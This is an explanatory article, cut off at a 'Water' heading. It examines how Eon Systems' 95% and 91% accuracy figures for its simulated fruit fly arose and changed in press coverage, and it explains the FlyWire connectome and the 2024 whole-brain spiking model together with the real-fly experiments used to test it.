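# Eon Systems' reported 95% behavioral accuracy for its simulated fruit fly

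## What is the simulated fly, and what accuracy was reported for it?

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup in San Francisco, released a video of a simulated fruit fly that walks to food, cleans its antennae and eats. A computer model of a fruit fly's brain steers the simulated body. By April, the press was reporting that the simulation copied the behavior of real flies with 95% accuracy.

The earliest traceable version of the 95% figure dates from March 2026, when Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross used it to describe a model of the fly brain that *Nature* had published in 2024. That model had no body, so it could not walk or groom. Later reports applied the figure to the moving fly on the screen. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, gave 91% for the moving fly, and the company's homepage used the same number for the 2024 model. None of Eon's statements from March 2026 includes a calculation,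 so the wording of each claim is the first evidence of what the numbers measure.

### The map of the fly's brain

A brain consists largely of neurons, cells that signal to one another across tiny junctions called synapses. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Synapses in dense tissue are too small to see clearly with an ordinary light microscope, so researchers who want a complete map usually use electron microscopes. They embed the brain in resin, cut it into thousands of very thin slices and image each one.

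A neuron appears in each image as only a small outline, and the hard part is matching outlines from one slice to the next. Machine-learning software now does most of this. Princeton University (2025) describes how the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung and his team mapped a piece of mouse brain. Software traced the contour of every neuron through the stack of images, a step called segmentation, and people then proofread the result. Proofreading matters because a single false join fuses two neurons into one, and a missed join cuts off a branch and all its synapses.

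Seung also belongs to the FlyWire Consortium, which made the fly map. The consortium completed the first connectome of a female fruit fly in 2023, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, and published it in October 2024. The connectome covers the brain of one adult female *Drosophila melanogaster*, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The best-known earlier connectome, of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, has 302 neurons.

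A connectome records the position of each synapse and the number of synapses between any two neurons, but not the neurons' activity. Researchers also can't tell from the wiring alone whether a neuron excites or inhibits its partners, so they use another machine-learning program that infers from a synapse's appearance which chemical messenger the neuron releases. FlyWire leaves out everything below the neck, including the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which turns commands from the brain into leg and wing movements. Google's *5 amazing visuals* presents a newer map of a male fly that includes both the brain and the nerve cord, but the fly in Eon's video uses the FlyWire map.

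Philip Shiu and colleagues used the FlyWire map to build a computer simulation of the whole fly brain, which they described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (*Nature*, October 2024). Every simulated neuron follows the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule, in which its voltage rises with input, leaks back to rest, and triggers a spike when it reaches a threshold. A researcher switches on some of the neurons, such as those that sense sugar, and the program computes which others fire and how fast.

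The 2024 brain model has no body, so it predicts movement only indirectly. Researchers pick a neuron that drives a muscle in the living animal and treat its simulated firing as a sign that a real fly would make the movement. Any accuracy figure for "behavior" in that model therefore depends on comparing simulated neurons with living flies.

### Eon Systems and its video

Eon is a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose alongside profit. It works toward whole-brain emulation, running a copy of a brain on a computer in enough detail that the copy behaves as the original would. Untapped Ventures, one of its investors, announced a $3.5 million seed round led by Protocol Labs. Eon aims to emulate a complete mouse brain within two years, according to its careers page, *Join Us in Mapping the Future of Intelligence*. A mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons,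 about 500 times as many as a fly brain.

Eon Systems eventually aims to upload human brains. *Upload the Human*, a version of its homepage archived on March 6, 2026, lists a forecast price of $7 million per person in the second year, for terminal patients and early adopters, falling to $100,000 by the sixth. The page also includes one of the accuracy figures among the company's reasons for thinking the plan can work.

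Eon scans mouse tissue and did not make the fly connectome. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* says the startup itself mapped the fly's wiring from electron microscopy, and attributes that account to Wissner-Gross. But Andregg credited FlyWire in the first lines of his announcement. Eon's connection to the earlier research is Shiu, the first author of the 2024 paper, who now works for Eon and is listed on its homepage as head of emulation.

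In the video, a fly crosses a sandy virtual arena toward slices of banana, following taste cues invisible to the viewer. Virtual dust gathers on it, and it stops to brush its antennae with its forelegs, then walks on to the banana and eats. Beside the arena, points of light in the shape of a fly brain flicker over the caption "simultaneous brain emulation". The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* singles out this detail as part of the video's effect on viewers. The video does not show the fly taking off, escaping a threat or walking backward.

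Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post published two days after Andregg's announcement, explains how the simulated fly was built. A team of five, including Shiu, connected the 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body other researchers had published. The body has 87 independent joints and moves in MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes forces and contacts. The brain and body models exchange information every 15 milliseconds. The brain model sends a few commands, such as to turn or change speed, and ready-made controllers in the body model compute the leg movements. Eon Systems called the system an integration of existing models and "a work-in-progress".

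When The Decoder covered the launch, the code for the 2024 brain model was public, but the code linking it to the body was not. Outsiders checking an accuracy figure could therefore rerun the brain model but not the embodied fly.

### Eon's own statements

Wissner-Gross posted the video in early March, a couple of days before Andregg's announcement, according to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. He also wrote an essay, *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, for his Substack newsletter, *The Innermost Loop*. The essay was out by 8:21 on the morning of March 8, when Clark sent an extract to a mailing list in *The First whole-brain emulation*.

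The 95% figure comes from this essay by Wissner-Gross, who writes that the 2024 brain model, with its "more than 125,000 neurons", "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". He immediately adds that the model was disembodied. Human Progress reprinted the passage, and General_Effort shared the same sentences on a science forum on March 8 in *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, so the wording is not in doubt.

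The sentence refers to the model's predictions of real flies' motor behavior. Wissner-Gross does not say which movements he means, how many predictions he counted or what would have made a prediction wrong. In the next paragraph he turns to the new demonstration ("Now the brain has somewhere to go") without saying that the 95% comes from the older work, which is enough to explain most of the later confusion.

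Andregg (2026) followed on March 8 with a thread on X, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, in which he wrote that the uploaded fly has "91% behavior accuracy with only 4 things". The four things are the graph of connections, the strength of each connection as measured by its number of synapses, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the leaky integrate-and-fire rule. He took the result as a sign that the wiring carries much of the information, which he considered good news for emulation in general.

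Taken literally, this claim is about the embodied fly and goes further than Wissner-Gross's, but the four listed ingredients fairly describe the 2024 brain model. The fly in the video also needs a simulated body, walking controllers, and links between brain and body that Eon's team chose by hand. If only the four ingredients went into the 91%, it probably isn't a score for the whole moving system.

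The homepage supports the same reading. In the version saved on March 6, two days before the thread, Eon Systems puts "91% Accuracy" above a sentence about the 2024 *Nature* paper, in which the model's predictions "matched the real fly's neural responses". So the company had already used the 91% figure for a model without a body. This copy of the page was on a web-hosting service, not at Eon's usual address, and may have been a draft, but the text is the company's own.

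It also changes what the number measures. A neural response is a neuron's activity, such as firing when sugar touches the fly's mouthparts, and researchers check predictions of it by recording from that neuron. Behavior is movement that an observer can see. A model might correctly predict that a fly will extend its proboscis, the tube-like mouthpart it feeds with, but get the firing rates of many neurons involved wrong. Another version of Eon Systems' homepage, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, stored on March 13, labels the accuracy figure "Match to natural responses", which could refer to either neural responses or behavior.

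Another percentage on Eon Systems' March 6 homepage makes "neural responses" harder to take literally. The company says its AI predicts neural firing patterns from anatomy with 70% accuracy, and it calls the gap between structure and function the hardest open question in neuroscience. The 70% seems to refer to a separate project that uses recordings of neurons' voltage. But Eon would probably not describe the problem that way if it could already match a whole brain's neural activity at 91% from wiring alone. The 91% more likely measures some coarser kind of agreement, such as the share of yes-or-no predictions that came true.

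Eon Systems' technical post of March 10 contains no accuracy figure. The company wrote that the 2024 model recovers "substantial sensorimotor structure" for behaviors such as feeding and grooming, and that the embodied fly does not yet prove that structure alone can produce the animal's full range of behavior. It added that it was still drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is.

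### How the figure changed in the press

Within about a day, an automatic news summary had applied the 95% figure to the virtual fly. Ground News' *Fruit Fly Brain Model Walks, Feeds Inside a Computer*, online by March 9, says the emulation produced walking and feeding "with 95% motor prediction accuracy". Further down, it correctly attributes the 95% to the connectome-based model. It also dates Eon's demonstration to "Wednesday, Oct. 2", the day in 2024 when *Nature* published the FlyWire papers, so the software evidently mixed up the old research and the new video.

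Human writers made subtler versions of the same mistake. Tangermann's Futurism article, *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, correctly attributed the 95% to the 2024 research but described it as accuracy in predicting "the motor behavior of the simulated fly". The 2024 research simulated only the fly's brain, and a model that predicted the movements of its own simulation would have proved little. The article then quotes a sentence from the *Nature* paper about real neurons that respond to taste and that a fly needs in order to start feeding, but that sentence contains no percentage.

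Though short, Startbase's March 11 news item *Neuroscience & AI* includes the essential qualification, reporting 95% accuracy for motor behavior "but without a body". However, it credits the result to the FlyWire connectome, which is a map. It should have credited the model built on that map, because the model produced the predictions.

In April, Wright wrote in the Gizmodo article *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* that an AI algorithm matches the firing of the virtual neurons to those in a real fly brain "with an accuracy of 95%, according to Eon". Eon did not describe the figure this way in any of its March statements. Wissner-Gross had used 95% for motor behavior, and the homepage had used 91% for neural responses. Wright may have gotten the claim directly from Eon, or he may have combined Wissner-Gross's number with the homepage's description. The mention of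 a matching algorithm is also puzzling, because the 2024 brain model is a set of fixed equations on a wiring diagram. Machine learning helped produce the diagram and identify the chemical messengers, but the simulation does not adjust its neurons to fit recordings.

By April 17 the news site NewsBytes was reporting, without any new test of the fly, that the simulation copied real fly behavior with 95% accuracy. General readers are most likely to remember this version, which differs most from the sentence in Wissner-Gross's essay.

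| Date (2026) | Where the claim appears | Figure | What is supposed to be accurate | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Homepage of Eon Systems | 91% | Match to real flies' neural responses | 2024 brain model |
| By March 8 | Wissner-Gross's essay, as in Human Progress | 95% | Prediction of motor behavior | 2024 brain model |
| March 8 | Andregg | 91% | "Behavior" | Embodied fly |
| By March 9 | Ground News | 95% | Motor prediction, in walking and feeding | Embodied fly |
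| April | Wright | 95% | Match to real neurons' firing | Brain of the embodied fly |
| By April 17 | NewsBytes | 95% | Copying of real fly behavior | Embodied fly |

A few outlets printed both 95% and 91%. M2's *Flies In The Machine* gives 95% for the 2024 model and 91% for the virtual fly. Eon had also used 91% for the model without a body, so the two percentages probably reflect different ways of counting, neither of which need involve the body. Nothing from Eon supports reading the difference as a four-point loss of accuracy caused by adding a body.

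### What Eon has said since

In *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), The Verge's reporter found the phrase "91% behavior accuracy" hard to interpret, despite having a master's degree largely about animal behavior. The reporter asked Andregg for details, and Andregg replied with a link to the technical post. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, pointed out to the reporter that the post did not explain the 91%, and said that Eon should compare the fly with real data on clearly defined measures.

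When the reporter raised the experts' objections, Andregg stood by the word "uploaded" but conceded that the work "isn't a perfect replica of a fly". In his replies in the article, he discusses what counts as an upload but does not explain the 95% figure.

Eon does not seem to have corrected or explained either number in news coverage up to early December 2026, although a change on the company's own website could have been missed. On December 6, the description of Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) still said that 139,255 neurons drive a simulated body "to walk and groom at 91% behavior accuracy". Andregg had never named walking or grooming as the behaviors behind his figure.

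## How does a wiring diagram become a working brain model?

A connectome is a static map. Shiu and colleagues turned one into a simulation by adding a strength for each connection, a sign that makes the connection excitatory or inhibitory, and the leaky integrate-and-fire rule. Andregg credited his 91% to the connectome and these three additions.

### The rule every neuron follows

A spike is a brief electrical pulse that runs from a neuron to its synapses and acts on the cells beyond them. The model tracks two numbers for each neuron: the voltage across its outer membrane, v, and the recent input that has not yet faded, g. Shiu and colleagues call g a conductance, though in their equations it has units of millivolts. Three lines describe how the numbers change:

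dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

g → g + w, each time a spike arrives

Here V₀ is the resting voltage, T and τ are time constants, and w is the weight of the connection that the spike came through. Without input, g is zero and the voltage leaks back to V₀. Input moves the voltage toward V₀ + g, and if g held steady, the voltage would cover about 63% of the distance in a time T. But g shrinks by about 63% in every interval τ, so the effect of a single spike soon fades unless more spikes follow.

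When a neuron reaches the threshold and spikes, the program returns its voltage to rest, sets g to zero and holds the neuron there for a short refractory period, which limits firing to roughly 450 spikes a second. The spike affects the receiving neurons after a fixed delay. Its weight w at each connection is the number of synapses times 0.275 mV, positive if the sending neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory.

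| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Resting voltage, V₀ (also the voltage after a spike) | −52 mV |
| Threshold for a spike | −45 mV |
| Membrane time constant, T | 20 ms |
| Decay time of synaptic input, τ | 5 ms |
| Delay between a spike and its effect | 1.8 ms |
| Refractory period | 2.2 ms |
| Weight per synapse | 0.275 mV |

Shiu and colleagues borrowed every value except the last. The resting voltage, the threshold, and the membrane's resistance and capacitance (whose product is T) come from *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017), a simulation of a circuit that flies use for navigation. Real fly neurons vary enormously in size, but in the Shiu model a tiny visual cell and a large motor neuron have identical electrical properties.

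### How many synapses does it take to fire a neuron?

The figure of 0.275 mV is easy to misread as the amount by which one synapse raises the voltage. It is the amount by which one synapse raises g, and most of that input has faded before the voltage can catch up. Suppose a neuron is at rest and a volley of simultaneous spikes raises its g by a total of G. Solving the equations gives, with t in milliseconds after the volley takes effect:

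v − V₀ = (G/3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

The factor of one third is τ/(T − τ), or 5/15. The expression peaks after about 9.2 ms, at 0.157 times G. A single synapse adds 0.275 mV to G, so it raises the voltage by at most 0.043 mV. The voltage must rise 7 mV, from −52 to −45 mV, so G must be about 44.4 mV. Dividing that by 0.275 mV gives 161.6, so 162 excitatory synapses must each deliver a spike at the same moment.

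Far fewer synapses are enough if the input keeps coming. At 100 Hz a spike arrives every 10 ms. Each spike adds w to g, and this addition decays with a time constant of 5 ms, so g averages half of w. The voltage settles around V₀ plus that average. Reaching threshold requires 0.5 × 0.275 × N = 7, so N = 50.9, or 51 synapses. This calculation ignores the ripple in the voltage between spikes. If the spikes are evenly spaced and arrive together, the peaks are about 4% above the average and 49 synapses are enough. Shiu and colleagues drive their input neurons with randomly timed spikes, so a chance cluster can occasionally fire a neuron with fewer synapses.

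An ordinary connection is much smaller than this. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an average of about 12.6 synapses per connection, after excluding connections with fewer than five. A spike through such a connection raises the receiving neuron's voltage by about half a millivolt. It would take 13 such inputs spiking at once, or about four firing steadily at 100 Hz, to make that neuron fire.

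*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024), the main paper on the FlyWire connectome, reports 15,837 very strong connections, with more than 100 synapses each, or about 1 in 170 of the connections with at least five. But a single spike from one neuron will rarely make another neuron fire. In the model, activity spreads where several active neurons connect to the same target, or where a strongly connected neuron fires fast. The wiring diagram determines where that happens.

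### Where the synapse counts come from

Machine learning helps make the wiring diagram, before the simulation begins. Dorkenwald and colleagues used one neural network to align the images and another to segment them, and proofreaders then made about 3 million corrections. The team estimates that these corrections, which took an average of 79 seconds each, add up to 33 years of work for one person.

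In *Automatic Detection of Synaptic Partners in a Whole-Brain Drosophila EM Dataset*, Buhmann, Sheridan and colleagues (2021) trained another network to find synapses by marking the receiving side of each one and pointing from there to the sending side. They trained it on 1,965 synapses that people had annotated in three small cubes of one brain region. Across the whole brain, it proposed 244 million synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues discarded duplicates, low-scoring detections and those outside any traced cell fragment, which left about 130 million. Of these, 54.5 million join two proofread neurons.

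The detector makes many mistakes on individual synapses. Buhmann and colleagues measured its accuracy with the F-score, which penalizes both missed and false detections and equals 1 for perfect agreement, and got between 0.59 and 0.73 in four brain regions. Human annotators also disagreed with each other, scoring 0.73 to 0.83 on three test cubes. The detector is much better at identifying whether two neurons share a substantial connection, which matters more for a simulation. With five synapses as the cutoff, it was correct for 92% to 96% of pairs in the two regions tested.

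The counts are also too low. Most receiving sites lie on thin twigs, which are hard to trace back to their neuron, and Dorkenwald and colleagues could attach only 44.7% of them to a proofread cell. A typical simulated neuron therefore lacks more than half of its real inputs. A larger weight per synapse would largely make up for evenly spread losses, but no single weight can correct for these, because the share of attached sites varies between brain regions and the detector performs worse on sensory neurons.

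Even a perfect synapse count would be only a proxy for the strength of a connection. Dorkenwald and colleagues expect a connection with many synapses to be stronger than one with few, other things being equal. But they point to evidence that in some fly neurons an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one. Shiu and colleagues give both kinds of synapses the same magnitude.

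### Excitation or inhibition

Whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron depends on the neurotransmitter, or chemical messenger, that the sending neuron releases and on the receiving neuron's receptors. *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (Eckstein, Bates and colleagues, 2024) describes the neural network that infers the transmitter from images, which human experts cannot do reliably for insects. The researchers collected 3,025 neurons whose transmitter was known from genetic or staining experiments. These neurons had roughly 211,000 sites where they send signals, and the researchers cut out a cube of image, 640 nanometers on a side, around each one. They trained the network on most of these neurons and tested it on others.

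The network predicts which of six transmitters a synapse uses: acetylcholine, glutamate, GABA, dopamine, serotonin or octopamine. It was right for 87% of individual synapses. Neurons generally release the same small-molecule transmitter at all their synapses, so Eckstein and colleagues also assigned each neuron the transmitter predicted most often across its synapses. These assignments were right for 94% of neurons.

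Shiu and colleagues reduced the six categories to two. If more than half of a neuron's sending sites looked like GABA or glutamate sites, they treated all of its connections as inhibitory. Otherwise, they treated them all as excitatory. Across the FlyWire brain, about 55% of neurons are predicted to use acetylcholine, 24% glutamate, 14% GABA and 7% one of the remaining three, so nearly two in five are inhibitory in the model.

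The brain model treats acetylcholine, serotonin and dopamine as excitatory, so confusing one with another doesn't change a connection's sign. Some of the classifier's worst errors were of this kind. It mistook many sensory neurons that release acetylcholine for serotonin neurons, and labeled the Kenyon cells, which take part in learning about smells, as dopamine neurons. Serotonin was its least reliable category, with only a third of the known serotonin cell types identified correctly.

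Glutamate is a bigger risk because it can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, and researchers have no practical way yet to tell which it does at each connection across the whole brain. Shiu and colleagues assume that it always inhibits, as experiments in the fly's smell system suggest. When they made it excitatory instead, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

The transmitter prediction is the last step that uses machine learning. Shiu and colleagues did not train the simulation itself. They contrast their model, which has one free parameter, with a trained model of the fly's visual system, which has 734.

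### The one free parameter

That parameter is the weight per synapse. Shiu and colleagues set it using MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the fly's proboscis. They used MN9's simulated firing as a stand-in for proboscis extension. They chose 0.275 mV because, at that value, sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 Hz drive MN9 to roughly 80% of its maximum rate.

The weight scales the strength of signals across the whole brain. If it is too low, activity dies out before it reaches the motor neurons, and if it is too high, activity spreads to neurons that should stay silent. Only its size relative to the 7 mV between rest and threshold matters, so doubling both would not change when any neuron spikes.

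Shiu and colleagues chose the weight to make sugar activate MN9 in the model, so that activation is not an independent success. But the weight multiplies all connections alike, so the information about which of the brain's neurons lie between the tongue-like tip of the proboscis and its muscles has to come from the map. The researchers also kept the same weight when they moved from feeding to antennal grooming, which uses a different circuit.

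To test whether the map mattered, they also shuffled the connection weights at random across the brain, keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak ones, and switched on the sugar neurons at 100 Hz. MN9 fired robustly in every simulation with the true weights, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled weights. This rules out the possibility that any network with the right mix of weights would carry sugar signals to MN9, but it is a weak test because random shuffling breaks nearly every pathway in the brain. The precise value of the weight matters less, since most predictions held when it was raised or lowered by 30%.

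### Running an experiment on the model

For a taste experiment, Shiu and colleagues pick the sugar-sensing neurons on the left side, where the reconstruction is more complete, and make them fire at random moments at a chosen average rate between 10 and 200 Hz. The program then applies the equations to the whole brain for one simulated second. They repeat this 30 times and average each neuron's firing rate. Each simulated second takes about five minutes to run on a single processor thread.

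Of 127,400 simulated neurons, only 45 fire when the sugar neurons run at 10 Hz and only 455 when they run at 200 Hz. Researchers can then activate one of the responding neurons by itself to see whether it can make MN9 fire, or leave the sugar input on and delete one neuron's output to see whether MN9 fires less. Each result is a prediction about what a living fly will do when an experimenter switches the same neuron on or off.

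Shiu and colleagues began with feeding because the entire route from taste neuron to motor neuron lies inside the mapped brain. Walking is harder to study this way because commands to the legs travel through descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, and the FlyWire map includes these neurons only as far as the neck.

### What the model leaves out

Many real neurons fire even without a stimulus, but the model's neurons are all silent at baseline, so inhibition can only cancel excitation. An inhibitory spike that reaches a silent neuron only lowers its voltage briefly below rest. The model therefore can't reproduce a common arrangement in which one neuron activates a second by silencing a third that was inhibiting it.

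Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it has no effect in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that a chain of inhibition explains the difference. Phantom inhibits a cell type called Scapula, which inhibits Roundup, a neuron that connects to feeding motor neurons. In real flies, activating Phantom perhaps frees Roundup from Scapula's inhibition. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so there is no inhibition to remove.

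Neuromodulators are messengers that alter how other neurons respond, often slowly and at a distance. Dopamine, serotonin and octopamine frequently act this way, but the model treats them as ordinary fast excitation. It also omits neuropeptides, small protein-like messengers of which the fly has dozens. The model wrongly predicted that a cell type called Usnea is not essential for feeding. When researchers disabled a gene that Usnea cells need to process neuropeptides, real flies showed the same feeding defect as when the cells were silent, so Usnea probably acts through a neuropeptide.

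Gap junctions are channels that let current pass directly from one neuron to another. The FlyWire images are not sharp enough to show them, so two neurons that communicate only through gap junctions are unconnected in the simulation. Some neurons signal without spikes, by releasing more or less transmitter as their voltage changes. The model has no such neurons, so a voltage below the spiking threshold has no effect on the cells downstream.

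Each simulated neuron is also a single point without branches. A synapse at the tip of a long branch counts as much as one close to where spikes begin, whereas in a real neuron the signal may weaken on the way. This simplification is less accurate for large neurons whose parts work somewhat independently. Dorkenwald and colleagues give the example of CT1, a cell in the visual system that has 6,399 downstream partners and might be better described as many small units. In the model, input to any part of CT1 affects all of it equally.

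The model also leaves out hunger and thirst. A hungry fly extends its proboscis more readily, and Shiu's earlier experiments showed that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and some of the cells they contact. The model responds the same way whether the fly is starved or has just eaten. To imitate hunger, a researcher has to raise the firing rate of the sugar neurons by hand.

Finally, the model cannot learn. Real flies form long-term memories partly by changing the strength of their synapses, but the simulation keeps those strengths constant, and nothing that happens in one run affects the next.

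Because of these simplifications, Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate. They rely on comparisons, such as whether adding a bitter taste makes MN9 fire less. They expect the worst results in circuits with a lot of background inhibition or neuromodulation, and they warn that precise timing may be inaccurate.

### Why the number of neurons varies

Articles about the simulated fly put its neuron count at 125,000, 127,400 or 139,255. All three numbers come from different stages of the same map, which the FlyWire team kept correcting and extending and published in numbered releases. Shiu and colleagues simulated all 127,400 proofread neurons in release 630. In their abstract, they rounded this down to "more than 125,000", the phrase that Wissner-Gross repeated next to his 95% figure.

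Lin and colleagues counted 127,978 neurons in the same release, when the optic lobes, the brain's visual areas, were only about 80% complete. Dorkenwald and colleagues describe a later release, 783, which has 139,255 neurons. Most of the added neurons are photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells of the eyes. They should make little difference to experiments on taste, in which sugar activates only a few hundred neurons. But the predictions published in 2024 came from a simulation with 127,400 neurons, not 139,255.

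## Which predictions were checked on real flies?

Shiu and colleagues tested the 2024 brain model on two fly behaviors, extending the proboscis to feed and grooming the antennae. They ran new experiments and compared the model with results that they or their collaborators had already published. A match with an older result is weaker evidence, because the researchers knew that result when they built the model. But the model had only one free parameter, so they had little room to fit it to what they knew.

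The experiments measured different things. In an activation experiment, a researcher switches on one type of neuron in a living fly and watches whether the fly moves. In a silencing experiment, the researcher switches off a type of neuron and counts how many flies still make a movement they would normally make. In calcium imaging, the flies carry a gene for a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active, and a microscope records the glow. This measures the neuron's response but does not directly measure movement.

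### Switching on 106 types of neuron

The largest test was an activation screen in the subesophageal zone, the part of the brain that receives taste signals and contains the motor neurons of the proboscis. Researchers had already bred fly strains that let them target 138 cell types there. These types make up about a third of the region's neurons, according to an estimate by Shiu, Sterne and colleagues in *A leaky integrate-and-fire computational model based on the connectome*, the May 2023 preprint of the *Nature* paper. In each strain, a chosen gene turns on only in cells where two genetic switches are both active, which usually limits it to one cell type.

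To simulate a cell type, the team first had to find it in the FlyWire map. Two sets of researchers independently compared the shapes of neurons in light-microscope images with those of the reconstructed neurons in the map. The team kept the 106 cell types on which both sets of researchers clearly agreed.

Shiu and colleagues bred each strain of fly to carry CsChrimson, a channel that opens in red light and excites the neuron containing it. The females ate food containing retinal, a chemical the channel needs, for two days. The researchers then anesthetized them with carbon dioxide, fixed them to a glass slide with nail polish and let them recover for two hours. They shone a red laser on each fly and noted whether it extended its proboscis within five seconds. They tested ten flies per strain, and the person scoring did not know each fly's strain.

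In the first round, the researchers counted any movement of the proboscis. If a strain showed any, they bred a second batch and counted only extension of the rostrum, the segment that the motor neuron MN9 lifts. They did not record from MN9 in the screen. The comparison assumes that faster firing in MN9 makes the rostrum more likely to lift, and Shiu and colleagues acknowledge that the exact relationship is unknown.

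Each simulation made all the neurons of one type fire at 50 Hz, and it counted as a prediction of rostrum extension if MN9 fired at all. The model predicted extension for 11 cell types, and 10 of them did make real flies extend the rostrum. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 produced extension.

Both the prediction and the result were yes-or-no. A cell type that made one fly in ten lift its rostrum counted the same as one that worked in every fly, so the score does not measure how well the model predicts the strength of a response. When several strains gave access to the same cell type, the researchers reported the one with the highest extension rate. This makes real effects harder to miss, but it also makes false positives more likely.

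The result depends partly on the simulated firing rate. At 200 Hz, the model wrongly predicted extension for five more cell types. At 10 Hz, it predicted extension for only six types, apparently five of them correctly, though the paper gives the two numbers in the wrong order. Laser light does not drive every real neuron at one known rate, so none of these simulated rates is clearly the right one to compare with the flies.

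The article names three of the five errors at 50 Hz: Tentacular, Phantom and Usnea. All three neuron types moved the proboscis in flies but not in the model. Tentacular and Phantom are probably inhibitory, and Shiu and colleagues attribute both errors to the model's lack of background activity.

The same limitation also produced some of the correct answers. An inhibitory cell type activated alone can never make MN9 fire in the model, whatever its connections, so the prediction is always "no extension". That was usually correct because few cell types in the screen moved the rostrum. If nearly two in five of the 106 cell types are inhibitory, as in the simulated brain as a whole, the wiring did not affect about 40 of the predictions.

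The good result for the remaining cell types also depends on having the signs of the connections (excitatory or inhibitory) largely right, as well as the connections themselves. When Shiu and colleagues assumed glutamate was excitatory instead of inhibitory, the false-positive rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%, or from one false alarm to roughly 15.

### The sugar circuit

The model's predictions about sugar could be compared with earlier experiments. In *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* (2022), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues traced a route from sugar-sensing neurons to MN9. They activated each cell type along this route in 30 flies and found ten that cause proboscis extension. They also silenced these ten types one at a time and used calcium imaging to see which tastes each type responded to.

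Shiu and colleagues count all ten as correct predictions of a response to sugar. For these cell types, the evidence from flies is neural activity. But at least one of the predictions was wrong. Their imaging experiments had shown that Usnea responds to water and not to sugar, and the 2024 paper later lists Usnea's predicted sugar response as an error. Another of the ten, Fdg, did not respond when sugar touched the proboscis, but it did respond when the researchers activated sugar-sensing neurons with light, which is closer to what the simulation does.

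The model also predicted that eight of the ten types would make MN9 fire when activated alone. The corresponding observation in flies is a movement, the extension of the proboscis. The two misses were again Phantom and Usnea.

This is an easier test than the screen. All ten cell types cause extension in real flies, so a model that predicted extension for every neuron would have scored ten out of ten. The 2022 team also found these cells by tracing connections from sugar-sensing neurons through the same electron-microscope images that FlyWire uses, so a simulation built on the same wiring was likely to send activity through them.

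The sugar comparison and the screen also overlap. Nine of the ten cell types come from the collection of strains used in the screen, and only Zorro required a different genetic method. So some of the screen's ten correct predictions of extension were probably for cell types whose effect the laboratory had already published.

Silencing is a harder test, because the model has to predict which neurons the fly depends on. In the model, Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons at eight rates between 50 and 120 Hz while removing the output of one neuron at a time. They called a neuron required if removing its output reduced MN9's firing by at least 20% at any of these rates.

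The paper reports that flies need five of the ten cell types for normal extension to sugar, and that the model identified three of them. Silencing a fourth reduced MN9's firing by a statistically significant amount, but less than 20%. Usnea is one of the two the model missed.

In the earlier paper, Shiu and colleagues found that silencing reduced extension for six cell types, not five, with a weak sugar solution (50 millimolar sucrose). All six receive input directly from sugar-sensing neurons. Silencing the three types farther along the route had no effect. The 2024 article does not explain the difference in totals.

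Roundup, one of the three types farther along, connects directly to motor neurons. Shiu and colleagues describe it as the premotor neuron with the strongest predicted silencing effect. Yet silencing it did not reduce real flies' responses to 50 millimolar sucrose, so the prediction looks like a false positive. The "three of five" figure does not include such errors because it covers only the cell types that flies turned out to need.

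The model did reproduce a broader pattern seen in real flies. In the model, removing a single neuron mattered most when the sugar-sensing neurons fired slowly, because stronger input could reach MN9 by other routes. When Shiu and colleagues doubled the sugar concentration to 100 millimolar for real flies, only two of the cell types still reduced extension when silenced.

Silencing any one of these cell types made extension less common but did not eliminate it. The Transmitter overstated the effect when it said the silencing experiments "blocked the behavior".

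The simulation also reproduced the way a fly curves its proboscis toward sugar that touches it on one side. In the model, sugar-sensing neurons on one side activate the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly, which would lift that side of the proboscis more and bend it toward the sugar. Researchers had seen this curve in earlier behavioral experiments, some of them on blowflies. Shiu and colleagues did not score it in new experiments.

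The model predicted that 47 neurons respond to sugar and can each activate MN9 on their own, and that 14 of these are also required. The researchers could test only the cell types for which they had suitable fly strains, so much of this list is still untested.

### Why Usnea is a problem for the model

The model was wrong about Usnea in every test described so far. It predicted a response to sugar that real Usnea cells do not show, and it failed to predict the effects of activating or silencing them.

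In the preprint, Shiu and colleagues explained Usnea the same way as Phantom, as a probably inhibitory cell type. They also said the neurotransmitter prediction might be wrong. For the final paper, they added the experiment that points to a neuropeptide instead. Usnea also connects back onto the neurons that sense sugar and water, and Shiu and colleagues suggest it may adjust their sensitivity.

The neuropeptide explanation for Usnea rests on an experiment in flies, whereas the explanation for Phantom remains speculation.

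### Water

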